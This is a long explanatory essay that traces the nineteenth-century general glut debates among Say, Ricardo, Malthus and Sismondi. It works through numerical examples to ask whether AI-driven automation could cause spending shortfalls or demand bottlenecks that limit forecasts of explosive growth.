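# The general glut debates and what they teach about forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth

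## What is a general glut, and why does it matter for growth forecasts?

A general glut is an excess of production over spending across a whole economy, so that firms in every line of business can make more than they can sell. Economists argued from the early nineteenth century until the 1930s about whether one could happen, and artificial intelligence revived the argument in 2026. Most people live on what they earn by working, so if machines do most of the work, it is unclear who would buy the output.

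The former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2026) wrote in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* that people in the AI industry had no answer when he put this to them. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, concluded from simple models that output would probably not shrink, though weak demand could hold growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. The pseudonymous cousin_it (2026) argued in a LessWrong forum post, *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, that the question rests on a fallacy, because AI companies can buy energy, land and services from one another without any human customers. Part of this disagreement is real, and part comes from people using "demand" to mean different things.

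### Partial and general gluts

Imas's essay starts from an island where people live on fish and coconuts, and a simplified version of that island shows how a general glut differs from an ordinary surplus. Suppose the islanders produce 100 fish and 100 coconuts a day, each selling for $1. Every dollar of the price goes to someone as wages or profit, so the islanders' income is $200 a day. Now suppose they want to spend $80 on fish and $120 on coconuts. Twenty fish go unsold, but the island is also 20 coconuts short. This is a partial glut, which means there is too much of some goods and too little of others. Fish get cheaper, coconuts get more expensive, and some of the fishers switch to gathering coconuts.

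Suppose instead that the islanders spend $80 on fish and $80 on coconuts, and put the other $40 in a jar. The result is a general glut, in which 20 fish and 20 coconuts go unsold and there is no shortage anywhere for the surplus workers to fill.

The jar matters because, without money, anyone who brings fish to market does so to get coconuts, so too many fish on offer also means too few coconuts. Say's law, the claim that producing goods creates the income and the demand that buy other goods, builds on this idea. It led David Ricardo, arguing with Thomas Malthus in the early nineteenth century, to accept that partial gluts could happen but not a general one. *The Citrini effect* (2026), a press article that connects the AI question to that debate, gives the later reply of John Maynard Keynes and others that a firm can sell what it makes and then hold on to the cash.

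### Output, income and spending

National accounts rest on the same bookkeeping as the island. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) measures gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, in three ways: it adds up production by industry, or incomes such as wages and profits, or spending. The spending version is

Y = C + I + G + (X − M)

where Y is output, C is households' consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, and X − M is net exports, meaning exports minus imports. Apart from errors of measurement the three totals agree, since every purchase is somebody's income.

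The equation holds even when people spend too little to buy everything produced, because statisticians count a firm's unsold stock as investment, as though the firm had bought its own goods. During the island's general glut, the accounts show $160 of consumption and $40 of investment, which add up to the $200 of output, but the investment consists of 20 fish and 20 coconuts that nobody bought. Economists therefore define aggregate demand as the total spending on an economy's output that people and firms intend. If it included unplanned stock, it would always equal output and could not explain a glut.

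Producers with unsold stock cut back the next day. Say the islanders spend $80 a day whatever they earn, plus 40 cents of every dollar of income. With an income of $200 they spend $160. Producers then make only $160 worth of goods, so income drops to $160 and spending to $144. Income then drops to $144 and spending to about $138. Income stops falling near $133, where the islanders spend everything they earn. By that point the unsold fish are gone and a third of the island's capacity stands idle. A general glut in a modern economy also shows up more in unemployment and idle factories than in full warehouses.

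The saving did damage only because nobody borrowed the money and spent it. If a toolmaker borrows the $40 and pays islanders to make nets and ladders, spending is back at $200 and everyone has work. The island eats a little less now but can produce more later. Saved income supports output only if someone invests it or the government borrows and spends it. A single island could also export its surplus, but the world as a whole can't, so a forecast of world output can't rely on exports to fill a gap in spending.

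The identity also exposes a problem with a scenario from Citrini Research, a firm of equity analysts. Its note, which went viral in February 2026, imagined that output would keep growing through 2028 while consumer spending collapsed. It called this "Ghost GDP", output that the national accounts record but that never circulates. But if consumption collapses and GDP does not, some other part of spending must have risen to make up the difference. *The Citrini effect* makes the objection in terms of cash, arguing that AI companies that hoarded their revenue would push GDP down. It adds that these companies are in fact desperate to spend on data centres. These points don't show that a general glut is impossible, but they do show that anyone who believes in one has to explain who is saving and why nobody invests the savings.

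### What sets the gap between production and spending

Potential output is what an economy could produce if it fully used its workers, machines and technology. For the island it is $200 a day. *The Output Gap*, an International Monetary Fund explainer by Jahan and Mahmud, describes a negative output gap, when actual output is below potential, as spare capacity caused by weak demand. Economists can't observe potential output directly, so they estimate it, often by fitting a trend through past output, and they are least sure of the most recent years. Such a trend would be slow to reflect a sudden jump in what machines can do.

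Two further quantities connect automation to spending. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Sophia Cho and John Williams put it at 60 to 65% in the US nonfarm business sector between 1970 and 2000, and at about 55% in recent years. The marginal propensity to consume is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends on consumption, 40 cents in the island example. *Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, a Boston Fed paper, found that it was lower for wealthier US households between 1999 and 2013. Federal Reserve (2025) research found a similar pattern in spending out of wealth. The wealth gains of the past 15 years went largely to high-income households, so they raised consumption less than evenly spread gains would have.

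The worry about AI is that it could shift income from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of it. In Imas's illustration, workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. With a labour share of 60%, an extra dollar of national income therefore adds 62 cents of consumption, and each ten-point fall in the labour share lowers that by 7 cents. Unless someone invests what the owners save, output falls.

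Whether anyone does depends partly on the price of borrowing. The natural rate of interest is the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate at which total spending equals potential output. On the island, it is the rate at which toolmakers want to borrow exactly $40 a day. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* defines it similarly, as the real short-term rate expected in an economy at full strength with stable inflation. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) also gives a definition in which the rate balances saving and investment. In an economy without government or foreign trade, that definition is equivalent to the first, because subtracting consumption from both sides of Y = C + I, with Y at its potential, leaves saving equal to investment.

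The natural rate is as hard to observe as potential output. The St. Louis Fed compared six estimates for the end of 2025, which ranged from a little under 1% to a little over 3%. By the estimates that Cho and Williams use, the rate was between 2.5% and 4% for the last three decades of the twentieth century and is about 1% now. A low natural rate is a problem because central banks cannot push nominal interest rates much below zero, a limit called the lower bound. With inflation at 2%, a nominal rate of zero means a real rate of minus 2%. If spending would match potential output only at a real rate of minus 4%, cutting rates cannot close the gap.

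### Three claims about demand

Someone who predicts that AI-driven growth will run out of customers may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim is that AI will cause a spending shortfall, a slump in which total spending falls below potential output. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model such a slump in *Macroeconomic policies for AI*. Firms automate more tasks, which raises potential output and lowers the labour share. Workers then have less to spend, capitalists save much of what they gain, and firms that expect weak sales cut investment. Productivity rises while output falls, so unemployment is high. This result assumes that monetary and fiscal policy do not react. When the central bank in the model keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom, although a falling natural rate of interest may later push the policy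 rate to its lower bound. Fornaro and Wolf do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

A demand bottleneck, by contrast, is a long-run stall in which a shrinking consumer market makes further automation and innovation unprofitable. Imas's full island story is an example. The island has 100 workers and 10 owners, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Machines take over the fishing, and the workers move to the coconut groves. Then machines take over the groves too, and the workers earn nothing. Demand falls to the owners' 200 units a day, while the machines could make 10,000, so nobody has a reason to build another machine.

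A spending shortfall and a demand bottleneck are easy to confuse because both begin with workers who cannot afford to buy what firms produce. In a spending shortfall, actual output drops below potential, and lower interest rates or government spending can in principle bring it back. In a demand bottleneck, potential output itself stops growing because firms stop making the investments that would raise it. An economist who looked only at the output gap could miss this. A spending shortfall can also turn into a demand bottleneck. In what Imas calls the stagnation trap, interest rates cannot fall far enough, weak sales discourage investment, the stock of machines shrinks, and the economy settles at a low level of output.

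*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason why firms might shrink their own market. In its model, each firm does best by automating whatever its rivals do, even though together they erode the consumer demand they all need. Talking to one another would not help. A planner who cared only about profits would choose less automation. This explains why firms might automate too much, but a stall also requires the market to shrink until the next machine is not worth its cost. Purchases by other AI companies, cousin_it's alternative, would help keep that machine worth buying.

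The remaining claim is that spending shifts away from goods that become cheap and towards those that stay costly to make. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly between making goods and caring for the old, each producing one unit a day, and people want goods and care in equal amounts. Then AI makes goods workers ten times as productive. Workers move into care until the quantities match, when about 9 make 91 units of goods and the other 91 provide 91 units of care. Output rises by 82%. Even if goods needed no labour at all, output would only double. If prices follow labour costs, care goes from half of all spending to about 91%.

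To a manufacturer this can feel like a lack of customers, since productivity has risen tenfold and sales have risen far less. But every worker has a job and households spend all their income, so the limit is the supply of care. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) traces the idea that productivity redirects spending in this way to William Baumol's 1967 work, among others, and the idea is central to the case against an AI take-off in several recent growth models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews some of these models, including one by Jones and Tonetti in which tasks substitute poorly for one another and slowly improving human labour holds growth back. It also cites a model in which growth can still run away despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

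The old debates were about the spending shortfall and the demand bottleneck, which the participants did not separate for a long time. Malthus and the Swiss economist Sismondi saw unsold goods and unemployed workers, and they also doubted that an economy could go on saving and expanding without limit. Ricardo and Jean-Baptiste Say answered both worries with the same argument. The debates barely covered the shift in spending. It most resembles the partial glut, which Ricardo accepted could happen, in that money leaving one market turns up in another.

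### Explosive growth

Forecasters use "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the usual rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years and grows about fourteenfold in ten, whereas at 3% it takes a little over two decades to double. Forecasts on this scale mostly start from what an economy could produce. Some approaches to estimating AI's effects start from a production function, an equation that relates inputs such as labour and machines to output. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that none of the approaches of this kind that it covers consider the demand side. Fornaro and Wolf make a similar complaint about recent work on the macroeconomics of AI.

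That amounts to assuming supply-constrained growth, in which productive resources are fully used and growth depends on how much the economy can produce. In demand-constrained growth, it depends on how much people and firms buy, and weak demand may leave resources idle or lead firms to stop expanding. A forecaster has to specify which limit applies, because an advance in AI that reduces total wages can raise growth when supply is the limit but may lower it when demand is.

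## Why did Say and Ricardo think general overproduction impossible?

Businessmen in the early nineteenth century often complained that they could easily make goods but struggled to find customers, and they blamed slow sales on a shortage of money. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say disagreed in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, which he first published in 1803 and revised until 1826. He argued that customers can pay only with money they got by selling something themselves, so a merchant who wants more sales needs other people to produce more.

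### Products buy products

Say argued that whoever finishes a product will soon become a customer for other products, to the full value of what he has made. He imagined a cloth merchant who insists that he wants money for his woollens, not other goods. A farmer can buy plenty of the merchant's cloth after a good harvest but none if his crops fail, and the merchant wants the farmer's money only to buy raw materials, stock or food. Money in this account is like a cart that carries value from one person to the next and is then used again elsewhere. If trade outgrows the supply of coin, merchants find substitutes for it.

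Say offered the growth of France as evidence. He reckoned that people there bought and sold five or six times as many goods as they had under Charles VI, about four hundred years earlier, and that they could only have paid for the extra goods with other extra goods. This is good evidence that markets have no fixed size, but it doesn't show that sales never fall behind production for a year or two, since a comparison across four centuries would miss such slumps.

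The same reasoning convinced Say that people who live on what others produce add nothing to demand. When a priest buys a gown out of his salary, the money comes from a taxpayer who would otherwise have spent it on something else. Say concluded that good governments encourage production and bad ones encourage consumption.

He never denied that a single trade could produce too much. To see how he thought the surplus would clear, suppose a village has ten farm workers who each grow 10 bushels of corn a year and ten weavers who each make 10 yards of cloth. Corn sells for £1 a bushel and cloth for £1 a yard, so the village earns £200 and spends half on each. Then a better plough doubles what each farm worker can grow. The harvest rises to 200 bushels, but the villagers want only 120, however cheap corn gets.

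At the old prices, 80 bushels of corn have no buyer. But the farm workers grew that corn to exchange it for cloth, so the village now wants 180 yards of cloth and the weavers have made only 100. The surplus corn and the missing cloth are each worth £80. Corn gets cheaper and cloth gets more expensive, so four of the farm workers take up weaving, and the village ends up with 120 bushels and 140 yards. If prices settle in line with the labour that goes into each good, corn costs 50p a bushel. The village then spends £60 of its £200 on corn and £140 on cloth, so everything is sold and everyone has work.

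In *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce* (1820), Say applied this to a whole country. He argued that if France doubled its farm output without adding farmers, people would move into manufacturing and sell their goods to farmers and to each other.

Say made a testable prediction. When one product sells at a loss, he wrote, another earns unusually high profits, which attract labour and capital unless a government or some upheaval interferes. His reply to Sismondi, who had pointed to English manufactures flooding foreign markets, was harder to test. Say argued that countries such as Brazil produced too little to pay for these goods, and that heavy English duties kept out what Brazil did have to offer. He may have been right about the duties, but someone could explain any glut by claiming that other people produced too little.

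### Saving as another way of spending

The villagers spend everything they earn, but someone who saves is a harder case. James Mill, a Scottish writer and friend of Ricardo, took it up in his pamphlet *Commerce Defended* (1808, reprinted in his *Selected Economic Writings*). He was answering William Spence, who feared that landowners would put manufacturers out of work by spending less.

Mill's example is a landowner with £10,000 a year who has spent it all on a luxurious household. He decides to live on half and lends the other £5,000 to a local linen manufacturer. The manufacturer buys more flax, hires spinners and weavers, and pays carpenters and blacksmiths to put up looms. The whole £10,000 still gets spent, but half of it now goes to different people. The £5,000 spent on the household left nothing at the end of the year, whereas the linen business returns the £5,000 with a profit of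 perhaps 10%. The country therefore has £5,500 more goods than it would have had.

Spence had anticipated this reply. He wrote that borrowed money goes into producing more, and that this capital becomes harder to employ at a profit when people spend less. This argument is close to the demand bottleneck. Mill answered that a ploughman spends his wages just as a soldier does, and that the extra £5,500 of goods is extra purchasing power, since one half of a nation's goods always buys the other half. He added the condition that the goods must suit one another, so that each seller can find what he wants in return.

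David Ricardo needed this result for his theory of profits. Adam Smith had argued that profits fall as capital accumulates, because merchants crowd into the same trades. If all markets could be glutted at once, Smith would be right. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo held that profits fall permanently only when wages rise, and that wages rise permanently only when food gets harder to produce. To show that demand keeps pace with capital, he asked what a man with £100,000 a year would do with a gift of £10,000. Ricardo answered that, rather than lock it in a chest, the man would spend it, invest it or lend it to someone who would invest it, and that any of these would add to demand.

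### What the argument depends on

Ricardo's rich man keeps spending or investing only if somebody always wants something more. Ricardo accepted that people can have enough of a particular good, since a population can eat only so much corn and wear only so many shoes. But he agreed with Smith that the desire for houses, furniture and ornaments has no clear limit, so anyone who has enough wine will want better furniture or a larger house.

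Ricardo admitted one exception. If everybody gave up luxuries and cared only about accumulating, they might produce more necessaries than anyone could consume, and those goods would be in "universal glut". He called the case temporary and found it hard to imagine England devoting all its capital and labour to necessaries. It's still a large concession, because it makes the impossibility of a glut depend on how people behave. The exception becomes more plausible if enough of the income goes to people who want to accumulate and have little wish to consume.

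The argument also assumes that somebody invests whatever people save. Say thought people hurry to spend money because it loses value in their hands. Ricardo's example of the chest relies on the same assumption. James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, later pointed out that this assumption fails in a panic, when people do want to hold money.

Finally, prices have to adjust. Suppose corn in the village stays at £1 a bushel after the good harvest. The farm workers sell 120 bushels and have £120, and the weavers sell their cloth and have £100. The village then spends £120 on corn and £100 on cloth, which buys exactly what the weavers have made. The farm workers would still like 80 more yards, but they can't pay for them. So although the surplus corn is visible, the weavers see no shortage of cloth and have no reason to hire anyone.

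Ricardo knew that producers resist lower prices. He described a manufacturer who lets finished goods pile up and borrows to pay his bills, hoping the market will recover. He expected the delay to be brief, since either the price would recover or the manufacturer would give in and sell.

Ricardo and Thomas Malthus disagreed mainly about how brief slumps were. Malthus published his *Principles of Political Economy* in April 1820, and Sraffa and Dobb (2005) explain in *Editor’s Intro to Ricardo’s Notes on Malthus* that he intended it from the start as an answer to Ricardo. Ricardo wrote a long set of notes on the book, complaining that Malthus kept forgetting that to save is to spend, and lent the manuscript to friends. In December 1820 the two men argued for over two hours in front of a clergyman, Benjamin Newton. Newton recorded in his diary that Malthus blamed the current distress on unemployed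 capital, while Ricardo blamed it on misemployed capital, which he expected to find its proper channels soon. Ricardo saw a slump as a partial glut that had not yet cleared.

In his later exchanges with Malthus, Say defended the law differently, by counting something as a product only if it sold for enough to cover the cost of making it. The island's unsold fish and coconuts would then not be products, and it would still be true that products always find buyers. But this would be true by definition in any slump, however bad, so it wouldn't help a manufacturer judge whether he can sell twice as much next year. Mill risked a similar problem when he defined a nation's demand as its power of purchasing, though he also made the disputable factual claim that everyone spends every farthing he receives.

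### Ricardo changes his mind about machinery

For most of his career, Ricardo also applied Say's reasoning to machines. If new machinery quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, the stocking trade would dismiss some workers, but the owner of the capital that had employed them would use it to employ them on something else. In his fourth letter to Malthus, Say gave the example of the printing press, which by his day employed far more people than hand copying ever had. He acknowledged that employment grows this way only with goods that people buy much more of when the price drops, though he thought machines were useful even where sales could grow no further.

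In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles* and said he had been wrong about how machinery affects workers. He had assumed that anything that raises owners' income also raises the total output from which workers get their wages.

Ricardo's example is a capitalist who farms and also makes other necessities. He has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is a stock of food and necessities for paying workers. Over a year the workers produce £15,000 worth of the same goods. He sets aside £13,000 for next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a 10% profit on his £20,000. He then has half the workers spend the next year building a machine.

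| | Before | Year he builds the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Paid in wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

While half the workers are building, the other half produce only £7,500 of food and necessaries. The owner takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still worth £20,000, because he now has a machine worth £7,500, but the machine can't feed workers, so more than half of them lose their jobs. From then on the remaining workers and the machine need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the wages and yield the same profit. The owner is no worse off, and if the machine makes goods cheaper, his £2,000 buys more.

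There is no glut in this example, because afterwards the workers spend £5,500 and the owner spends £2,000, which together buy the whole £7,500. Ricardo also traced the effects on other trades. If a clothier replaces workers with a machine, he needs less corn to feed them, so the farmers who sold him that corn lose those sales. They move capital into making the cloth they can no longer get in exchange for corn. Say's correction works as he described, but the economy settles with less corn and fewer jobs.

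The chapter dismayed Ricardo's disciple J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist who had just published an article arguing that better machinery could never reduce the demand for labour. According to *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019), he held that machines lower prices, lower prices increase sales, and the growth in production re-employs the displaced workers. In a letter of 5 June 1821 (*McCulloch To Ricardo*), he accused Ricardo of surrendering to Malthus and wrote that if the two were right, the laws against the Luddites, who had smashed machines, were a disgrace.

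Ricardo replied on 18 June that his position was nearly the opposite of Malthus's. Malthus feared that machines would make more than people would consume, while Ricardo feared that they would often reduce output and leave people, whose wants are unlimited, without the means to buy. Cheaper goods benefit everyone who buys them, he wrote, but machinery can reduce the number of buyers. In his example, the owner gains even though output falls. A manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth worth £2 a yard, pays 9,000 yards' worth to his workers and keeps £2,000. With a machine he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500 of them, which bring him £2,250 even at £1 10s a yard.

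McCulloch asked whether machinery had ever reduced total output, and he thought output couldn't fall without prices rising. His objection to the examples is fair, because Ricardo chose their numbers and gave no instance from a real trade. Ricardo wrote that inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings, not money that already pays wages. He also thought that cheaper goods would help owners save more, which would in time create jobs, and that a country which discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad. If machinery raised the owners' income enough to keep total output from falling, he expected workers to gain too.

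The examples therefore fit badly with forecasts of explosive growth, in which output rises enormously, but another case in the same chapter fits better. A farmer with a hundred men finds that he can get a larger harvest by diverting the food of fifty of them to horses. The fifty men are worse off unless the farmer's income rises so much that he can afford them as well as the horses. The English economist Nassau Senior listed this mechanism in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830). He held that machinery could lower wages in general only if building it took labour away from producing workers' goods, or if the machine itself consumed more of those goods than it produced. The second condition is stricter than Ricardo's, since Ricardo's horses add to the harvest and the men still lose.

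Ricardo wrote to McCulloch on 30 June 1821 that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour, and "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist" and could not buy or hire a machine. This seems to conflict with his letter of 18 June, where he wrote that no class would suffer if God supplied ready-made steam engines that needed no labour. There he was thinking of a capitalist who gets the engine for nothing and so keeps his whole wage fund. But it is hard to see why that capitalist would keep hiring people if his engines could do everything, and the later letter implies that he wouldn't.

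Ricardo did not expect unsold goods even at this limit, because he assumed that owners always want more. Imas's island, by contrast, stalls because its owners want so little. If they had the tastes Ricardo ascribed to the rich, they would order larger houses and finer furniture, and the machines would stay in use. The workers' best hope would be that owners spent their money on servants. Ricardo thought workers should prefer this to spending on luxuries, because an owner who feeds and clothes servants employs both them and the people who make the food and clothing. If machines could also do the servants' work, output could keep growing with every machine in use while people who owned no machines had no income.

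## Why did Malthus and Sismondi think it possible?

Ricardo's argument depends on owners always finding a use for their income. Thomas Malthus, a clergyman famous for his essay on population, thought that owners who saved too eagerly would produce more than people wanted to buy at a profitable price. Sismondi thought machines and competition left wages too low for workers to buy what they made. Malthus's argument is an objection to AI forecasts in which owners put nearly all their profits into new machines, and Sismondi's is an objection to those in which wages collapse.

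### Malthus on saving too much

Malthus agreed that a country can keep getting richer only by saving, but he doubted that more saving always helps. In the last chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* (reprinted with Ricardo's replies in Ricardo's *Notes on Malthus's Principles of Political Economy*, 1951), he imagined landlords and capitalists who give up luxuries and use the savings to turn servants into workers who make goods for sale. The same number of people would produce more goods, while the rich had decided to buy fewer. Malthus asked who would buy the extra goods at a price that covered their cost.

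Malthus argued that newly hired workers could not buy all the extra output, because an employer hires them for what they produce beyond their own consumption. The employer has to want that surplus himself or find someone else to buy it. Malthus therefore counted demand as effectual only if buyers could and would pay enough to keep production going. If the output of both corn and cloth doubles, a sack of corn still buys as much cloth as before, but both may buy so little labour that neither is worth producing.

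Suppose that 100 workers each live on one unit of goods a year. Sixty of them make two units each, so output is 120 units. Those sixty consume 60 units, and the owners take the other 60. The owners consume 20 of these and pay 40 to the other 40 workers, who are their servants. Then the owners set the servants to making goods too, and output rises to 200 units. The workers consume 100 and the owners still want only 20, so 80 units are left without a buyer.

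On Ricardo's reasoning, the other 180 units go to the workers. The owners want to invest, which here means hiring, but there are still only 100 workers, so they bid the wage up to 1.8 units. Everything sells, but profit drops from 60 units on a wage bill of 60 to 20 units on a wage bill of 180, and the owners have little reason to keep saving. Malthus called this a general glut. Ricardo agreed that saving would stop, but he blamed a shortage of workers and asked whether the labourer's situation would be "miserable".

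Malthus expected many workers to lose their jobs, which requires the owners to behave differently. Suppose they expect low profits, so they invest nothing, consume their usual 20 units and keep the wage at one unit. Each worker makes two units and buys one, which leaves one for the owners to buy. The owners buy only 20, so only 20 people have work.

If the owners now take back their 40 servants, people who make no goods buy 60 units. Sixty workers can then sell what they make, and everyone has a job again. This was Malthus's remedy. He thought a country with great powers of production needed a body of "unproductive consumers", such as landlords, servants, soldiers and holders of government debt, who buy goods without adding to the stock for sale. He thought merchants and manufacturers would not fill the gap, because their aim in life was to save a fortune and they spent seven or eight hours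 a day in a counting-house. He wrote that if a populous country tripled its productive powers, its greatest difficulty would be distribution, and the change could be a great good or a great evil.

Ricardo replied that unproductive consumers help future production about as much as a fire in the manufacturer's warehouse. He is right when everyone has work, because goods that soldiers use up can't be invested. But he is wrong about the economy with 20 workers, where the servants' purchases put another 40 people to work making goods.

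### Ricardo's objection

Ricardo mainly objected, as Mill had to Spence, that saving only transfers the power to buy from one set of people to another. He imagined a farmer who uses 1,000 quarters of corn to hire men, ends the year with 1,300, hires more men and ends the next with 1,700, and so on until he has 10,000. Ricardo thought the word "accumulation" misled people into picturing a growing heap of corn, when workers eat all of it every year and grow more. Only expensive labour or poorer land would slow the farmer down.

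Malthus had little defence against this, because he defined saving as turning income into capital and conceded that the extra workers would consume as much as anyone. If owners invest all that they save, the result is high wages and full employment. For 80 people to be out of work, some of the savings must go unspent.

Malthus made two remarks that point towards a better argument, though he did little with them. In a footnote he wrote that a manufacturer who wants to provide for his children or buy an estate in a few years needs money, and no other good will do. He added that if the manufacturer cannot sell at a profit in money, he will slacken his efforts at once. In a letter of July 1821, Malthus wrote that money wages never fall until many workers have been unemployed for some time. The footnote suggests why people might hold on to money, and the letter why a fall in wages would not quickly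 end a glut.

Ricardo also thought it contradictory to say that capital and workers could both be idle. He compared it to saying that bread has no buyers while starving people have the means to buy it. But unemployed workers have only their labour to offer, and a baker doesn't want more labour unless he can sell more bread, so they don't trade even though both could gain.

In their 1821 letters, Malthus and Ricardo discovered that they had partly been answering different questions. Malthus said he wanted to explain why countries with vast productive powers leave them unused, and he argued that owners lacked a motive to use them. Ricardo replied that he did not dispute this and claimed only that goods, once produced, would find a buyer. He also conceded that too much saving would lower profits, but said that either more workers or more spending by employers would remedy this.

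Malthus seized on Ricardo's concession, arguing that because new workers take sixteen or eighteen years to grow up, the only remedy immediately available was more spending, which he had recommended. He thought it mattered little whether they called the result a glut. That is a fair point about growth, since investment stops when it is no longer profitable, whatever the result is called. But Ricardo had conceded only that high wages could squeeze profits, which does not imply that workers lose their jobs.

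If machines can do all the work, the owners of extra capital no longer have to bid for scarce workers, so the limit that Ricardo described disappears. But the well-paid workers who bought the 180 units are also gone, so the owners have to consume the surplus themselves or invest it in more machines. The economists Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky and Rosa Luxemburg later disagreed about whether owners could go on investing it indefinitely.

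### Wants and the love of ease

Malthus also doubted that people always want more. He imagined that machines let Britain make everything it consumed with a third of the labour. A peasant who would work extra hours for tea or tobacco might prefer rest to another coat, and a merchant who stayed in business to serve his guests champagne might not bother just to have more ordinary goods. He thought Britain had avoided this because it exported cotton, woollen and metal goods, worth over £29 million in the year to January 1818, in exchange for things like tea, sugar and wine.

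Malthus drew some of his evidence from the explorer Alexander von Humboldt's account of Mexico. Humboldt had calculated that half a hectare of bananas could feed more than fifty people, while the same area of wheat in Europe would not feed two. Yet the people who lived on the bananas had few comforts, and Malthus concluded that easy food had made them idle. As Ricardo complained, this is weak evidence about an industrial country, and Malthus himself acknowledged that political conditions made matters worse. Ricardo added that people who prefer rest to luxuries will not make the luxuries, so none can go unsold. Such a society would grow slowly because its people wanted little, but it would have no glut.

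The argument is much weaker if machines do all the work. Malthus's peasant weighs a coat against hours of labour, and he might well take the coat if it required no effort. Malthus recognised this, noting that Roman nobles who lived by plunder paid enormous prices for fancied luxuries because "a feather will weigh down a scale" when the other side is empty. But elsewhere he doubted that even people who come by a fortune without trouble always want as much as they can afford, and Imas's island stalls only if he was right about that.

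### Sismondi on wages and machines

Sismondi began as a disciple of Adam Smith. He argued for complete freedom of trade in a book of 1803, according to the biographical essay in his *Political Economy and the Philosophy of Government* (1847). The English slump after 1815 helped to change his mind. He published *New Principles of Political Economy* in 1819 and revised it in England for a second edition in 1827. Luxemburg's *The Accumulation of Capital* quotes it at length.

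Sismondi started from the worker's bargaining position. A worker who has no land or machinery, and too little food to last until he can sell his product, has to work for someone who has these things, and that person keeps the greater part of what the worker makes. Employers compete to produce more at lower cost, and one way to do so is to pay less. Luxemburg gives the example of Nottingham stocking-knitters, who in 1820 reported earning four to seven shillings a week for days of 14 to 16 hours.

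Sismondi then argued that what people earn limits what they consume. He wrote that Say and Ricardo had encouraged manufacturers to believe that any quantity of goods would find consumers, instead of warning them to count only on consumers with an income. Manufacturers could easily make this mistake. Sismondi's *Political Economy* (1815) explains that a man who works for himself measures his wealth by his own wants, while one who works for the market depends on the wants of everyone he might trade with. He cannot see those wants directly, so he expands whenever his capital seems likely to earn a return.

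Suppose 100 workers make 200 units and earn enough to buy 120, and the owners consume the other 80. A new machine then lets 50 workers make the same 200 units. If each worker still earns 1.2 units, the 50 workers can buy only 60. If the owners go on consuming 80 and invest nothing, sales cover output only when about 29 workers make about 114 units. Output has then fallen by more than two fifths, even though each worker can make twice as much.

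But the 60 units of wages that the workers lost have become profit. If the owners spend it, output stays at 200, and if they use it to hire the other 50 workers, output rises. Sismondi showed why workers might be unable to buy what they made, but not why the people who gained at their expense would leave the money unspent. Without that step, his argument proves that workers become poorer, not that there is a glut. Fornaro and Wolf's model of an AI slump includes that step.

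Sismondi also argued that people buy this year's output with last year's income, so when production jumps suddenly, they have too little to buy it all. Prices could fall to match, but then producers who had paid last year's costs would lose money.

Sismondi also used the Leipzig book fair, where booksellers swapped their stock, to answer a follower of Ricardo who held that producers' purchases from one another were all the demand they needed. Luxemburg quotes him as objecting that a bad book was still unsold after it changed hands at Leipzig, and that demand began only when a reader would pay for it. She thought the example crude. The example applies to firms that buy goods to resell, but a firm that buys a machine or electricity uses it up in production, so cousin_it's AI companies are not in quite the same position as the booksellers.

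Sismondi's reply to Say about adjustment was stronger. Say expected labour and capital to leave a glutted trade for a profitable one. Sismondi answered that the malady had only grown in the seven years he had been describing it, so he could not regard it as "mere frictions which always accompany a change". This doesn't prove the glut was general, since weavers starving because of power looms may be victims of a very long partial glut. But it shows that Say's correction, even if it works, can take long enough to ruin the people waiting for it.

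### The king and the crank

Sismondi's best-known image was also a reply to Ricardo. Ricardo had remarked that a capitalist who makes £2,000 a year doesn't care whether his capital employs a hundred men or a thousand, and suggested that a nation with the same rent and profits is no worse off with ten million people than with twelve. Sismondi replied that, if so, the only thing left to wish for was that the king, living alone on the island, should turn a crank and have automata do all the work of England. Karl Marx copied this reply into his *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*.

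This is a good objection to judging a country by its output or its profits, since England could produce as much as ever and support only one man. But it isn't an example of a glut, because the king sells nothing and so cannot run short of customers. He can produce as much or as little as he wants. If the English came back to the island with no income and no share in the machine, he would still have no reason to produce for them, and they would go hungry even though the machine could feed them. Whether output grows depends on what the king wants, as in Ricardo's letter about machines that do all the work.

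### Mummery and Hobson

In 1889 A. F. Mummery, a businessman and mountaineer, and J. A. Hobson, who had just given up school teaching, published *The Physiology of Industry*. Hobson had long tried to refute Mummery's views on excessive saving before accepting them. He later called the book the first open step in his heretical career, and after it appeared the London board that organised public lectures refused to let him teach economics. John Maynard Keynes quotes Hobson's recollection in a chapter reposted as *Keynes' Journey*. Others, including J. M. Robertson, were thinking along the same lines. Robertson's *The Fallacy of Saving* (1892) has chapters on Malthus and Sismondi as well as on Mummery and Hobson.

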